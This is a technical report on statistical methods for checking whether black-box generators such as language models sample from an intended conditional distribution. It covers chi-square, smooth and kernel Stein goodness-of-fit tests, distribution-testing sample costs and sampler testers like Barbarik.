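# Testing and correcting a black-box generator against a known conditional distribution

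## What the auditor knows and what counts as a faithful sample

A generator takes an input and returns an output with some randomness in it. Examples include a language model answering a prompt, an image model working from a caption, and a simulation started from a set of measurements. For some inputs, the people who rely on a generator know in advance how often each output should appear. An exam writer, for instance, wants the correct answer to fall equally often on A, B, C and D. An outside auditor may then want to find out whether the generator's samples follow the intended distribution, how they depart from it if they do not, and whether discarding some samples can make the rest follow it. The problem draws on three older parts of statistics: goodness-of-fit testing, which compares a sample with a stated distribution; density-ratio estimation, which compares two distributions point by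 point; and rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked eleven language models for a draw from a Bernoulli distribution with parameter 0.7, which gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. They sent each model the same short request 1,000 times, each time in a fresh session without its earlier answers. A faithful generator would return about 700 ones, with chance typically moving the count by about 14. One model, Llama-4-Scout, came close enough to pass a standard test. Eight of the other ten missed the target probability by between 0.27 and 0.32. A generator that returned 1 every time would miss by 0.30.

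In that experiment, 1 and 0 are both legitimate draws, so no single answer was wrong, and such a generator can't be graded answer by answer. According to *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), every outcome with positive target probability is valid, and what matters is how often each one comes up.

Varied answers don't guarantee a faithful sample either, because a random process can still be biased. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial systems 200 times each for six numbers between 1 and 49. The answers changed from call to call, but each system's most common ticket made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers.

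An attacker can sometimes exploit the bias. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who watches the picks and targets the least guarded server succeeds 75% of the time against a uniform patrol. Against the three Gemini models tested, the attacker succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

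### The two distributions and the auditor's access

For an input x, the output y should follow the target distribution f(y|x). It actually follows g(y|x), and "generator" refers to both the system and g. The generator is faithful at x if g(y|x) = f(y|x) for every y.

The system under audit includes everything between the request and the answer: the model, its sampling settings, and any program that extracts the outcome from the text. Arabi and colleagues assign responses with no usable outcome to an extra symbol with target probability zero, so a badly formatted answer counts as a departure from the target instead of being excluded.

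*AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by Cen and Alur, defines black-box access as the ability to query a system on inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs, but nothing further. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) applies the same restriction to language models, where the user can send a prompt and read the text that comes back but can't see the weights or output probabilities. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), however, a "black-box" auditor receives the model's probability for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the answer is a single token, such an auditor could get g directly from these probabilities and compare it with f by subtraction. This doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then describe the answer given that particular reasoning. This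 report uses the stricter definition from here on, so the auditor can only estimate g from samples.

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs it can produce. The auditor can recognise and discard anything the generator produces outside the target's support, but discarding can't supply outputs in the target's support that the generator never produces.

### Measuring the gap

The density ratio r = f(y|x)/g(y|x) compares the two distributions output by output. It is above 1 where the generator produces an output too rarely and below 1 where it does so too often. Take an input with three possible outcomes, A, B and C:

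| Outcome | Target f | Generator g | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The generator overproduces A by 0.1, which is a fifth of A's target share, and underproduces C by 0.1, which is half of C's. The ratio f/g averages 1 over the generator's draws whenever g covers the support of f. In this example, the average is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 ≈ 1.

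The literature commonly uses three summaries of the gap between two distributions. One is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For discrete outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which in the example is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. For two coins, it is the difference between their chances of heads. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that returned heads in 85% of 200 requested fair flips, an estimated distance of 0.35.

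The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of log r over draws from the target:

0.5 ln(0.83) + 0.3 ln(1) + 0.2 ln(2) ≈ 0.047.

The chi-square divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over draws from the generator:

0.6 × (−0.17)² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² ≈ 0.117.

Neither of these is symmetric in f and g. Exchanging them lowers the chi-square figure to 0.07, and this second version governs Pearson's classical test of observed against expected counts.

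The choice of measure affects which errors look serious. Total variation weighs the errors on A and C equally, but C accounts for 0.1 of the chi-square divergence of 0.117, because the generator returns C only half as often as the target requires. If a generator never returns an outcome of target probability 0.01 and is otherwise nearly right, its total variation distance can be just 0.01, while the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences, as defined above, are infinite.

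An auditor sees only samples, not these numbers, and so needs a test, which is a rule that turns samples into a verdict. The test's level is the chance of rejecting a faithful generator, and its power is the chance of rejecting an unfaithful one. Cen and Alur discuss these quantities as false and true positive rates, and they compare a test's null hypothesis to a legal presumption. Under a presumption of compliance, the auditor must produce the evidence, but the law could instead require the provider to prove compliance. That requirement is workable only with a tolerance, such as a total variation distance of at most 0.02, because no finite sample can distinguish a perfect generator from one with a very small error.

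### Four ways of knowing a target

"Known" can mean several things, and what an auditor can do depends on which of them holds.

The most convenient target is one whose density f(y|x) the auditor can compute for any x and y, such as the 0.7 coin or the three-outcome table. The auditor can then calculate the expected count of every outcome before calling the generator. For a continuous numerical output, the auditor can also use the probability integral transform, which replaces each output with its cumulative probability under the target. If the generator is faithful, the transformed values follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The auditor also knows the numerator of the density ratio exactly, so only g has to be estimated.

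Bayesian statistics often supplies a density only up to a constant. The auditor can evaluate a function proportional to f(y|x) but cannot compute the factor that makes it integrate to one, and so cannot compute expected counts or cumulative probabilities. The auditor can still compute the slope of log f with respect to y, because a constant factor in f doesn't change it. A family of tests named after the statistician Charles Stein uses this slope. Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf (2020), in *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels*, built two such tests for differentiable conditional densities. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) introduced measures of similarity between distributions, called kernels, that can be computed without the constant or samples from the distributions. The auditor can also use rejection sampling, which needs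 only the density ratio divided by its largest value. The unknown constant cancels in that division as long as the auditor works at one x at a time.

For other targets, the auditor can draw samples but has no formula for the distribution. For example, a program with several threads racing each other has a definite distribution of results, but nobody may be able to write it down. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) includes such targets among its 448 problems. It represents each target by 10,000 reference draws and compares these with 100 independent calls to the model. The reference draws add some noise, though *UnpredictaBench* reports that its results were stable when the reference set was redrawn. The auditor has to estimate the density ratio from the two sets of draws, and any rejection step inherits the error of that estimate.

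The least convenient case is a target known only through paired data (x, y), such as patients and their outcomes or films and their revenues. There may be only one y for any given x, and none at the x of interest. Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020), in *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled*, point out that this leaves too few samples for ordinary goodness-of-fit tests. They use regression instead: they describe the shape of the conditional distribution with a handful of coefficients, fit each coefficient as a function of x with any machine-learning method, and read off the values at the x of interest. This makes checking, diagnosis and repair possible, but all three depend on how well the regression carries information from neighbouring inputs. An auditor can also skip the regression and test whether two sets of pairs share the same conditional distribution. This is still an active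 line of research; *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) is a recent example.

### Fidelity at each input

A generator's pooled outputs can match the target distribution even when its distribution at every input is wrong. Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for two inputs that the auditor uses equally often. The generator follows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at one input, as in the table, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) at the other. The pooled outputs then follow (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) exactly. A test on the pooled counts has no power against this generator, however many samples the auditor draws, although a user who has only one of these inputs receives samples from the wrong distribution.

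A test of one variable alone can miss errors in how it depends on another. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers, X and Y, in one long response. All three models passed a test on the Y values alone but failed when the test kept only the Y values paired with a positive X.

For a language model, x is the full text of the prompt, and rewording the prompt can change g a lot even when the target stays the same. When Żatuchin tested Grok 4.5, the model gave its most common ticket in 8% of answers to a plain request for six random numbers, and in 72% when the prompt asked for "lottery numbers" instead.

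Xiao and colleagues show a sound way to test a generator one input at a time. They tested 101 coins, with target probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and made 100 separate calls for each. They then added up the absolute errors, so that too many ones at one setting could not offset too few at another. With 100 calls per coin, even a perfect sampler would score about 3 by chance. When there are too many inputs to test separately, the auditor can keep each output paired with its input and test the pairs jointly. Jitkrittum and colleagues offer two such tests, one of which also indicates where among the inputs the fit fails. They demonstrate this on the drop-off points of New York taxis given the pick-up point.

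### Independent calls and batch generation

An auditor who wants 1,000 samples can make 1,000 separate requests or ask for 1,000 values in one response. The same model can pass under one procedure and fail under the other. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o passed the 0.7 test when it listed all its values in one response, but missed by 0.31 when it gave each value in a separate request.

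The reason is that a model writing a list conditions on the values it has already produced. After a long run of ones it can add some zeros, so the overall shares come out about right, but the values are no longer independent draws from g(y|x). Gu and colleagues found batches of digits with reasonably accurate frequencies in which the sequence repeated every ten values. They also ran the batch request many times and found that the first values of the lists did not follow the target.

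A batch of 1,000 values is one sample, and it comes from a different input and has a much larger output than a request for a single value. Its target is the distribution of 1,000 independent draws, and the share of each value within one list tests only a small part of that. Batch results are useful to someone who will use whole lists, but they are weak evidence about a system that makes one random choice per request, such as the server patrol. The tests and corrections that follow assume independent calls unless stated otherwise.

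However, separate requests do not guarantee independent answers, because a provider may store answers and reuse them for identical prompts. Żatuchin could not rule this out as a cause of the repeated tickets.

### Check, explain, sharpen

Mukhopadhyay and Wang combine these pieces into one problem. Given a black-box model that returns samples of y for a given x, they set three tasks. The first is to check whether the samples come from the true conditional distribution. If they do not, the second is to explain why by plotting the contrast density, which is the density ratio as a function of the output's rank under the generator, and the third is to sharpen the samples, by a form of rejection, until they agree with the true distribution.

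Their true distribution comes from nature or society, and the analyst must estimate it from paired data. A failed check could therefore be the fault of either the generator or the estimate. An auditor who can compute the target does not have this problem. They can also request as many outputs at a single x as the budget allows. This removes the shortage of samples that led Mukhopadhyay and Wang to use regression, so textbook tests apply. The other two tasks benefit less because both need the density ratio, whose denominator is the generator's own distribution, and the auditor still has to estimate that from samples.

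## Testing the samples at a single input

An auditor fixes an input x, makes n independent calls to the generator and compares the n outputs with the target f(y|x). The best comparison depends on whether the outputs are categories or numbers.

### Chi-square for categories

Karl Pearson's chi-square statistic compares the observed count O of each outcome with its expected count E, which is n times the outcome's target probability:

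X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For a faithful generator, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of outcomes. The auditor rejects the generator if X² is above a threshold that a faithful generator exceeds 5% of the time. With three outcomes, the threshold is 5.99.

In the earlier three-outcome example, the target is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the generator's distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Over 200 calls, the expected counts are 100, 60 and 40 under the target, and 120, 60 and 20 under the generator. The generator's expected counts give X² = 20²/100 + 0 + 20²/40 = 14. A generator that matched the target would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand audits.

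Counts vary from audit to audit, so the auditor also needs to know the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects an unfaithful generator. For such a generator, X² approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with noncentrality parameter n Σ (g − f)²/f. A larger parameter shifts the distribution to the right, which makes rejection more likely. The sum is the version of the chi-square divergence that equals 0.07 in this example, so the parameter is 0.07n. At the 5% level, the power is about 0.37 with 50 samples, 0.66 with 100 and 0.93 with 200.

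The chi-square approximation is poor when some expected counts are very small; a common rule of thumb is that each should be at least five. An auditor who can simulate the target doesn't need the approximation. The seminar slides *Testing Goodness of Fit* recommend Monte Carlo simulation, in which the auditor draws many samples of size n from the target, computes the statistic for each, and sees where the observed value falls among the simulated values.

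### Kolmogorov-Smirnov for continuous outputs

An auditor could sort numerical outputs into bins and apply the chi-square test, but the verdict might then depend on the bins. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. It takes the share of samples at or below each value y, written Fₙ(y), and finds the largest gap between this share and the target's cumulative probability F(y|x):

D = max over y of |Fₙ(y) − F(y|x)|

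For large n, the 5% threshold is about 1.36/√n, or 0.096 for 200 samples. The same threshold works for every continuous target because the probability integral transform, U = F(y|x), turns each test into a test of uniformity. Language models often give rounded answers, which violate the continuity assumption.

The test is good at detecting a distribution that has shifted to one side, but it is weaker when an excess in one place and a shortage nearby cancel before the cumulative gap can grow. For example, in the artificial "butterfly" data of Mukhopadhyay and Wang, y equals either x or −x plus Gaussian noise, so at x = 2 its distribution has two peaks, near −2 and 2. As a first guess, they used a single Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.55. If this Gaussian is the target and a generator returns the two-peaked distribution, the two cumulative curves never differ by more than about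 0.08. The threshold for 50 samples is 0.19, so a test with that many samples will usually miss the second peak.

### Smooth tests and the qDIV statistic

Smooth tests, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937, look for departures of particular shapes. The auditor transforms each output to U = F(y|x) and averages a series of polynomials over the transformed values. Mukhopadhyay and Wang use six Legendre polynomials, scaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the uniform distribution and no two are correlated. The first two are

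Leg₁(u) = √3 (2u − 1) and Leg₂(u) = √5 (6u² − 6u + 1).

The average of Leg₁ moves away from zero when the outputs are too high or too low overall, and that of Leg₂ when they are too spread out or too concentrated. The later polynomials respond to skewness, heavy tails and extra peaks. The statistic, qDIV, is the sum of the squared averages:

qDIV = Σⱼ₌₁⁶ [ (1/n) Σᵢ Legⱼ(Uᵢ) ]²

For a faithful generator, each average has variance 1/n, so n × qDIV approximately follows a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom, which has a 5% threshold of 12.6. In the two-peak example, the true average of the fourth polynomial is about −0.56, and the six squared averages add up to about 0.32. With 50 samples, the noncentrality is therefore 16 and the test has power of nearly 0.9, while the same samples would usually pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. But six polynomials cannot detect very fine irregularities,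 and adding more would raise the threshold and weaken the test against simple departures.

Mukhopadhyay and Wang computed qDIV for three models of the butterfly data, each built on a different machine-learning method. They had 350 points and held out 15% for the test, or about 52. They give a chi-square null distribution with six degrees of freedom for qDIV but leave out the factor n. Without that factor, the random forest's 1.12 would have a p-value of 0.98, a near-perfect fit. Multiplying by 52 gives very different results:

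| Method | qDIV | 52 × qDIV | Recalculated p-value | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0466 | 2.42 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 1.12 | 58.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gradient boosting | 0.386 | 20.1 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 |

The last two printed p-values agree with the recalculation, allowing for rounding and for uncertainty about the exact number of points. The first does not, since a p-value of 0.82 would need a qDIV of about 0.056. The nearest-neighbour model passes and the other two fail with either the printed or the recalculated p-values.

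They applied the test to transformed values pooled from many inputs, to check real data against a fitted model. An auditor working at a single input instead tests the generator's outputs against a known target.

### Fits that are too good and samples that depend on each other

A very small X² is also suspicious, because independent draws scatter around their expected counts. With three outcomes, a faithful generator gives an X² below 0.10 only 5% of the time. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants matched his theory of heredity too closely. *Testing Goodness of Fit* mentions more than 50 later papers that tried to explain why. Mendel's gardener was the main suspect for a long time. A more recent explanation is that experimenters in Mendel's time had not yet learned to guard against unconscious bias.

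A generator can fit too well if it balances its outputs instead of drawing them independently. Suppose it repeats the sequence AAAAABBBCC. After 200 calls, the counts are exactly 100, 60 and 40 and X² is zero, but anyone who knows the sequence can predict the next output. One small X² is weak evidence of this, because a faithful generator will sometimes produce one, but the auditor can repeat the audit and add up the X² values. If the three-outcome generator is faithful, the total over 20 audits should be about 40, and the probability that it falls below 26.5 is 5%.

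Dependence can also make the fit look worse. Suppose a generator repeats its previous answer with probability 0.2 and otherwise draws correctly from the target, perhaps because the provider reuses some stored answers. Its long-run frequencies are right, but the repeats give the counts 1.5 times their usual variance. The chi-square test then rejects the generator about 14% of the time instead of 5%. An auditor who looks only at the totals could mistake the repetition for a wrong distribution.

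To tell the two apart, the auditor should keep the outputs in order and count how often each outcome follows every outcome, including itself. If the calls are independent, the frequency of each pair is the product of the two outcomes' frequencies. A chi-square test on the resulting three-by-three table of counts has four degrees of freedom, and with 200 calls it detects the repeating generator about 90% of the time.

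### What a pass establishes

A generator that passes may still be unfaithful, but the auditor can say that a discrepancy above a certain size would probably have led to rejection. With three outcomes, a 95% chance of rejection requires a noncentrality of about 15.4. Σ (g − f)²/f is always at least four times the square of the total variation distance, so 200 samples are enough to reject any generator at a distance of 0.14 or more with roughly that probability. The example generator, at a distance of 0.1, passes about 7% of the time.

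For a distance of 0.02, the same calculation gives about 9,700 samples. But with that many, the test also rejects generators with smaller errors. One that moves a probability of 0.01 from C to A would fail almost two-thirds of the time, although its distance is half the tolerance. If a regulator or contract allows some error, the auditor should estimate the distance and give a confidence interval, because a test of exact equality doesn't check whether the error is within the allowed limit.

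### How the number of outcomes drives the cost

The examples so far have few outcomes or a simple numerical scale, but when the number of outcomes k is large, most never appear in the sample. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2017) studies how to distinguish a generator that matches a known target exactly from one at a total variation distance of at least ε from it. For a fixed error probability, the number of samples required grows as √k/ε², whereas learning the whole distribution to within ε takes on the order of k/ε² samples.

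For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, these formulas give about 100,000 samples for the test and 100 million for learning the distribution. A string of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so even the test needs about 10¹⁷ samples, which would take more than 3,000 years to draw at a million calls a second.

The square root comes from repeated outputs. Suppose the target is uniform over a million outcomes, but the generator uses only half of them, with equal probability. A sample of 5,000 outputs contains about 12.5 million pairs. A faithful generator would produce about 12.5 matching pairs, while this one produces about 25. The auditor can usually distinguish the two generators after seeing at most 0.5% of the outcomes, without finding out which half is missing.

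Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an even simpler test achieves the best possible rate for uniform targets. The auditor computes the total variation distance between the sample frequencies and the target, and rejects if it is too large. In this example, the computed distance averages about 0.995013 for the faithful generator and 0.995025 for the other. The true distances are 0 and 0.5, so both averages are far too high, but the small difference between them carries the same information as the matching pairs. The researchers extend the result to other known targets by converting them into uniform ones over a set of outcomes six times as large.

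An auditor can reduce the error probability δ by repeating the test and taking a majority vote, but this multiplies the number of samples by about log(1/δ). In the best test, the main term in the number of samples grows only with the square root of log(1/δ). For an error probability of one in a million, the factor is about 4 instead of 14. This difference matters to an auditor who tests thousands of inputs and needs a small δ for each.

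These formulas leave out constant factors. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), tests based on matching pairs, chi-square and total variation can all have optimal or near-optimal rates and still perform differently in practice. The sample sizes above are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates, and an auditor should simulate the chosen test before deciding how many samples to draw.

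Text has no fixed maximum length, so the number of possible outputs can be infinite. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats the case where a weighted automaton (a finite-state machine with probabilities on its transitions) describes the target distribution over strings. It truncates the problem to a finite set of strings, then applies a test for finite distributions. The resources this test requires still depend on how many strings remain.

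### Restricting the sampler to a subset

The √k barrier applies to auditors who can only request ordinary samples. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing*, consider an auditor who can also name a subset of the outcomes and receive a sample from that subset alone, with the relative probabilities unchanged. Researchers call this "conditional sampling", where "conditional" refers to restricting the output, not to the dependence of y on the input x.

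Their example is testing whether a lottery machine picks all its balls equally often. An ordinary test needs a number of draws proportional to the square root of the number of balls. If the inspectors can load the machine with only a few balls of their choice, the number of draws needed does not depend on the total number of balls. This works only if a ball's relative chance of being picked does not depend on which other balls are in the machine.

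Restricting the generator to pairs of outcomes lets the auditor use fewer samples. Suppose the target is uniform over 100-bit strings and a generator never produces half of them. The auditor draws one string from the generator and one from the target, then restricts the generator to those two. Half the time, the target's string is one the generator never produces, so the restricted generator always returns the other one. A faithful generator would return that same string ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024.

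*On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) turns this idea into a program called Barbarik2, which tests samplers that take a logical formula and return random solutions to it, with a stated weight for each solution. The program draws one solution from the sampler under test and one from a trusted but slow sampler. It then writes a new formula that allows only those two solutions, runs the sampler under test on it many times, and checks whether the first solution comes up too often. At the paper's settings, it repeats this for up to 14 pairs.

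The number of samples Barbarik2 needs grows with the square of the "tilt", the largest ratio between the target probabilities of two solutions. The tilt is 2.5 in the three-outcome example, but it reached about 10¹¹ in the Barbarik2 benchmarks. For one benchmark, the worst-case bound was 6 × 10²⁷ samples, but Barbarik2 rejected two faulty samplers on it after about 14,000 and 4,600 samples.

Meel and colleagues used Barbarik2 to test one sampler with a mathematical guarantee and two without. The test accepted the guaranteed sampler on all 35 problems that sampler could handle, and rejected the other two on 68 and 62 of 72 problems. However, the test is guaranteed to reject a sampler only if its total variation distance from the target distribution is at least 0.8. A coin that always lands heads is at a distance of only 0.5 from a fair coin, so acceptance at this setting is weak evidence of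 a sampler's quality.

Pote and Meel (2022), in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers*, removed the dependence on tilt. Their program Barbarik3 sorts outputs into groups whose target probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. It first checks whether each group comes up as often as it should, then compares pairs within each group. The number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. Barbarik3 finished all 87 real-world benchmarks, compared with 16 for Barbarik2, and needed 125,000 samples for one with 55 bits. The guarantee was again loose, covering only samplers at a distance above 0.9.

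Both programs give a verdict but don't estimate the distance. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) estimates the distance for samplers that can fix the first few bits of an output and generate the rest. The method draws a string from the generator and estimates its probability one bit at a time. At each step, it fixes the earlier bits and measures how often the next bit matches the string. The product of these frequencies estimates g for that string, and f comes from the target. The total variation distance is the average of max(0, 1 − f/g) over the generator's draws. In the three-outcome example, only A contributes, so the distance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5/0.6) = 0.1.

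For n bits and an error of ζ, the method needs on the order of n²/ζ⁴ samples. With ζ = 0.3, it used about 37 million on a 36-bit problem. Using ordinary samples to estimate the distance would take billions, because the number required grows almost in proportion to the number of outcomes. For short strings, ordinary sampling needs fewer samples than the method does. The method used about 3.4 million on an 11-bit problem, which has at most 2,048 outputs. An auditor could learn that entire distribution to the same accuracy from about 23,000 ordinary samples.

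The number of samples needed also depends heavily on which restrictions the auditor can use. *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (2019) gives a uniformity test for auditors who can fix any chosen bits, and the number of samples it needs grows as √n/ε². For an arbitrary known target, *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) cites a bound of about n² samples with the same kind of restriction. If the auditor can restrict the samples to any subset of strings, the number needed depends only on ε. The table applies some of these formulas to 100-bit strings with a distance or error of 0.1, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors.

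| What the auditor can request | Task | Approximate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | Test against a known target | 10¹⁷ |
| Samples with chosen bits fixed | Test for uniformity | 1,000 |
| Ordinary samples and choices between two outputs | Test against a known target (Barbarik3) | 500,000 |
| Samples with the first bits fixed | Estimate the distance from a known target | 100 million |

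For whole numbers, the natural subset is an interval. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a tester called Lachesis. The work it does depends on how smooth the distribution is instead of how many outcomes it has, so it can handle infinite ranges, such as that of the Poisson distribution. On binomial samplers, it was on average more than 1,000 times faster than the bit-by-bit method. It also caught nearly all the bugs that the researchers planted in binomial and Poisson samplers, and it accepted harmless changes to the code.

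These savings depend on a form of access that many auditors don't have. Lachesis requires the sampler's source code, which the researchers edited to keep the output in the chosen interval. Barbarik2 and Barbarik3 need only the sampler's inputs and outputs, but they restrict its output by changing the input formula. To detect a bad sampler, they assume that it treats the new formula as a restriction of the old one. Meel and colleagues call this "subquery consistency" and say nobody knows how to test for it. Without it, Barbarik2 still accepts good samplers, but a bad one could behave well on the two-solution formulas and pass.

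The same difficulty arises with language models. A prompt that asks a model to choose between two answers is a new input with its own distribution, which may be largely unrelated to how often the model gives those answers to the original prompt. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) defines a closer match, the prefix restriction, in which the auditor fixes the first symbols of a string. Language models write from left to right, so a provider could offer this by letting users supply the opening words of the answer. As with token probabilities, this fails when the model reasons before it answers.

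An auditor with only black-box access can always restrict a generator to a chosen subset by discarding every other output. The average number of calls per kept sample is 1 divided by the subset's probability under g. If the subset is two 100-bit strings and the generator is nearly uniform, each kept sample takes about 6 × 10²⁹ calls on average, far more than the ordinary test requires.

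## Testing across many inputs at once

An auditor can't always run the generator hundreds of times on one input. Inputs may be continuous, like a pick-up point on a map, or too numerous to test one by one, like the prompts that users send to a chatbot. Often the auditor has only a log with one output per input. A test must then combine evidence from many inputs, and some ways of combining it hide errors.

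### How pooling hides errors

The simplest approach uses the probability integral transform. Each input has its own target, but if the generator is faithful, U = F(y|x) is uniform at every input. The auditor can therefore pool all the transformed values and test them for uniformity.

Unfortunately, the pool can be uniform when the generator is wrong at every input. Suppose the auditor uses two inputs equally often. At one of them U has density 2u, so the outputs tend to be too high, and at the other it has density 2(1 − u), so they tend to be too low. The density of the pool is

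½ × 2u + ½ × 2(1 − u) = 1,

which is exactly uniform. The total variation distance from the target at each input is

½ ∫₀¹ |2u − 1| du = 0.25.

If the auditor picks between the inputs at random, the pooled values have the same distribution as those of a faithful generator. A 5% test then rejects 5% of the time, however many calls the auditor makes. Mukhopadhyay and Wang pooled their values this way, so although the nearest-neighbour model passed on the butterfly data, it may still have errors that cancel across inputs.

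The errors reappear when the auditor keeps each value with its input. The mean of U is 2/3 at one input and 1/3 at the other, and with 20 calls at each, a test comparing the two means rejects the generator about 98% of the time. Changing the mix of inputs also reveals the errors. If three quarters of the calls go to the input with density 2u, the pooled values have density 0.5 + u, which is not uniform. A faithful generator gives uniform values under every weighting of the inputs, so a good joint test checks many weightings at once.

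### Separate tests at many prompts

An auditor who can call the generator repeatedly on each prompt can still test each prompt alone, but must allow for the number of tests. With 100 prompts and a level of 5%, a faithful generator fails about five tests by chance, and it fails at least one with probability 0.994. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 here. For three outcomes, this raises the chi-square threshold from 5.99 to 15.2. If the generator follows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at one prompt, 200 calls there detect the difference with power 0.49 instead of 0.93. Restoring the lost power takes about 400 calls.

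Adding up the X² values works better for detecting small errors at many prompts, and the values cannot cancel because they are never negative. If the example generator makes the same error at all 100 prompts and the auditor makes 20 calls at each, a test on the sum almost always detects the error. Separate tests with the Bonferroni correction would detect it only about 8% of the time.

Summing X² across prompts is much less useful when each prompt has only one output. If the target is uniform over k outcomes, a single output gives X² = k − 1 whichever outcome appears, so the sum contains no information. An auditor with one output per prompt has to compare outputs from different prompts.

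### The kernel Stein discrepancy

One family of joint tests starts from a function whose average is zero if the outputs follow the target. Leave the input aside for a moment and let the target be a smooth density f(y) on the real line. Take any smooth function h for which h(y)f(y) vanishes at both ends of the line. The integral of the derivative of h(y)f(y) is then zero. Expanding the derivative gives Stein's identity:

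E[h′(Y) + h(Y)s(Y)] = 0 when Y follows f, where s(y) = d/dy log f(y).

Statisticians call s the score, and the auditor can compute it without the target's normalising constant. For a standard Gaussian target, s(y) = −y. Choosing h(y) = 1 gives E[−Y] = 0, which checks the mean. Choosing h(y) = y gives E[1 − Y²] = 0, which checks the variance if the mean is right. For a generator with the right mean but a variance of 1.5, this second expectation would be −0.5.

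Each choice of h detects only some errors, so the kernel Stein discrepancy takes the largest average over a whole family of functions. The family comes from a kernel K(y, y′), which measures how similar two outputs are, for instance by a Gaussian curve of the distance between them. The maximum has a closed form. Its square is the average, over pairs of independent outputs, of

H(y, y′) = s(y)s(y′)K + s(y) ∂K/∂y′ + s(y′) ∂K/∂y + ∂²K/∂y∂y′.

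The auditor can compute this from the generator's outputs and the score, without sampling from the target. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of outputs (Huang and Niu, 2025, *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy*). A linear kernel reduces this to linear growth but can miss errors that richer kernels detect.

No standard table gives the rejection threshold, so the auditor estimates it by resampling. In the wild bootstrap, the auditor gives each output a random sign, multiplies each pair's term by its two signs, and averages over the pairs to get one simulated value of the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets by chance. This works for a target fixed in advance. If the auditor knows only the target's family and fits its parameters to the same outputs, a bootstrap that ignores the fitting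 can reject at the wrong rate. Huang and Niu correct for this with a single fit and no samples from the fitted model.

A test that uses only slopes can miss errors in the weights of widely separated peaks. Suppose the target has two Gaussian peaks of variance 1, at −10 and 10, each with weight 0.5, and the generator gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.4, but the discrepancy is almost zero because the slope of log f near either peak hardly depends on the weights. Counting the outputs above and below zero would quickly reveal the error, so an auditor who expects separate peaks should do that too.

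### Conditional kernel Stein tests

Jitkrittum and colleagues extended the discrepancy to conditional targets in 2020. The auditor has n pairs (x, y), and the inputs can come from any distribution. The null hypothesis is that g(y|x) = f(y|x) except on a set of inputs with probability zero under that distribution. The test therefore can't detect errors at inputs that the distribution never produces.

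The statistic uses the slope of log f(y|x) with respect to y as the score. It also multiplies each pair's term by a second kernel w(x, x′), which measures how similar the two inputs are:

D = average over i ≠ j of w(xᵢ, xⱼ) × H((xᵢ, yᵢ), (xⱼ, yⱼ)).

The second kernel stops errors from cancelling. Suppose two equally common inputs share the same target, and the generator makes equal and opposite errors at them. Let w be 1 for two outputs at the same input and ρ for outputs at different inputs. The expected value of D is then proportional to 1 − ρ. If ρ = 1, w doesn't depend on the inputs and the errors cancel, as they did in the pool. A smaller ρ separates the inputs better. But when inputs are continuous, a very narrow kernel compares each output only with those at almost identical inputs, and there may be few of these.

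Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the true value of D is zero only if the generator matches the target at almost every input. The theorem requires both kernels to be rich enough, and Gaussian kernels of any width qualify. Some averages must also be finite, and the mean squared difference between the slopes of log f and log g must stay bounded across inputs.

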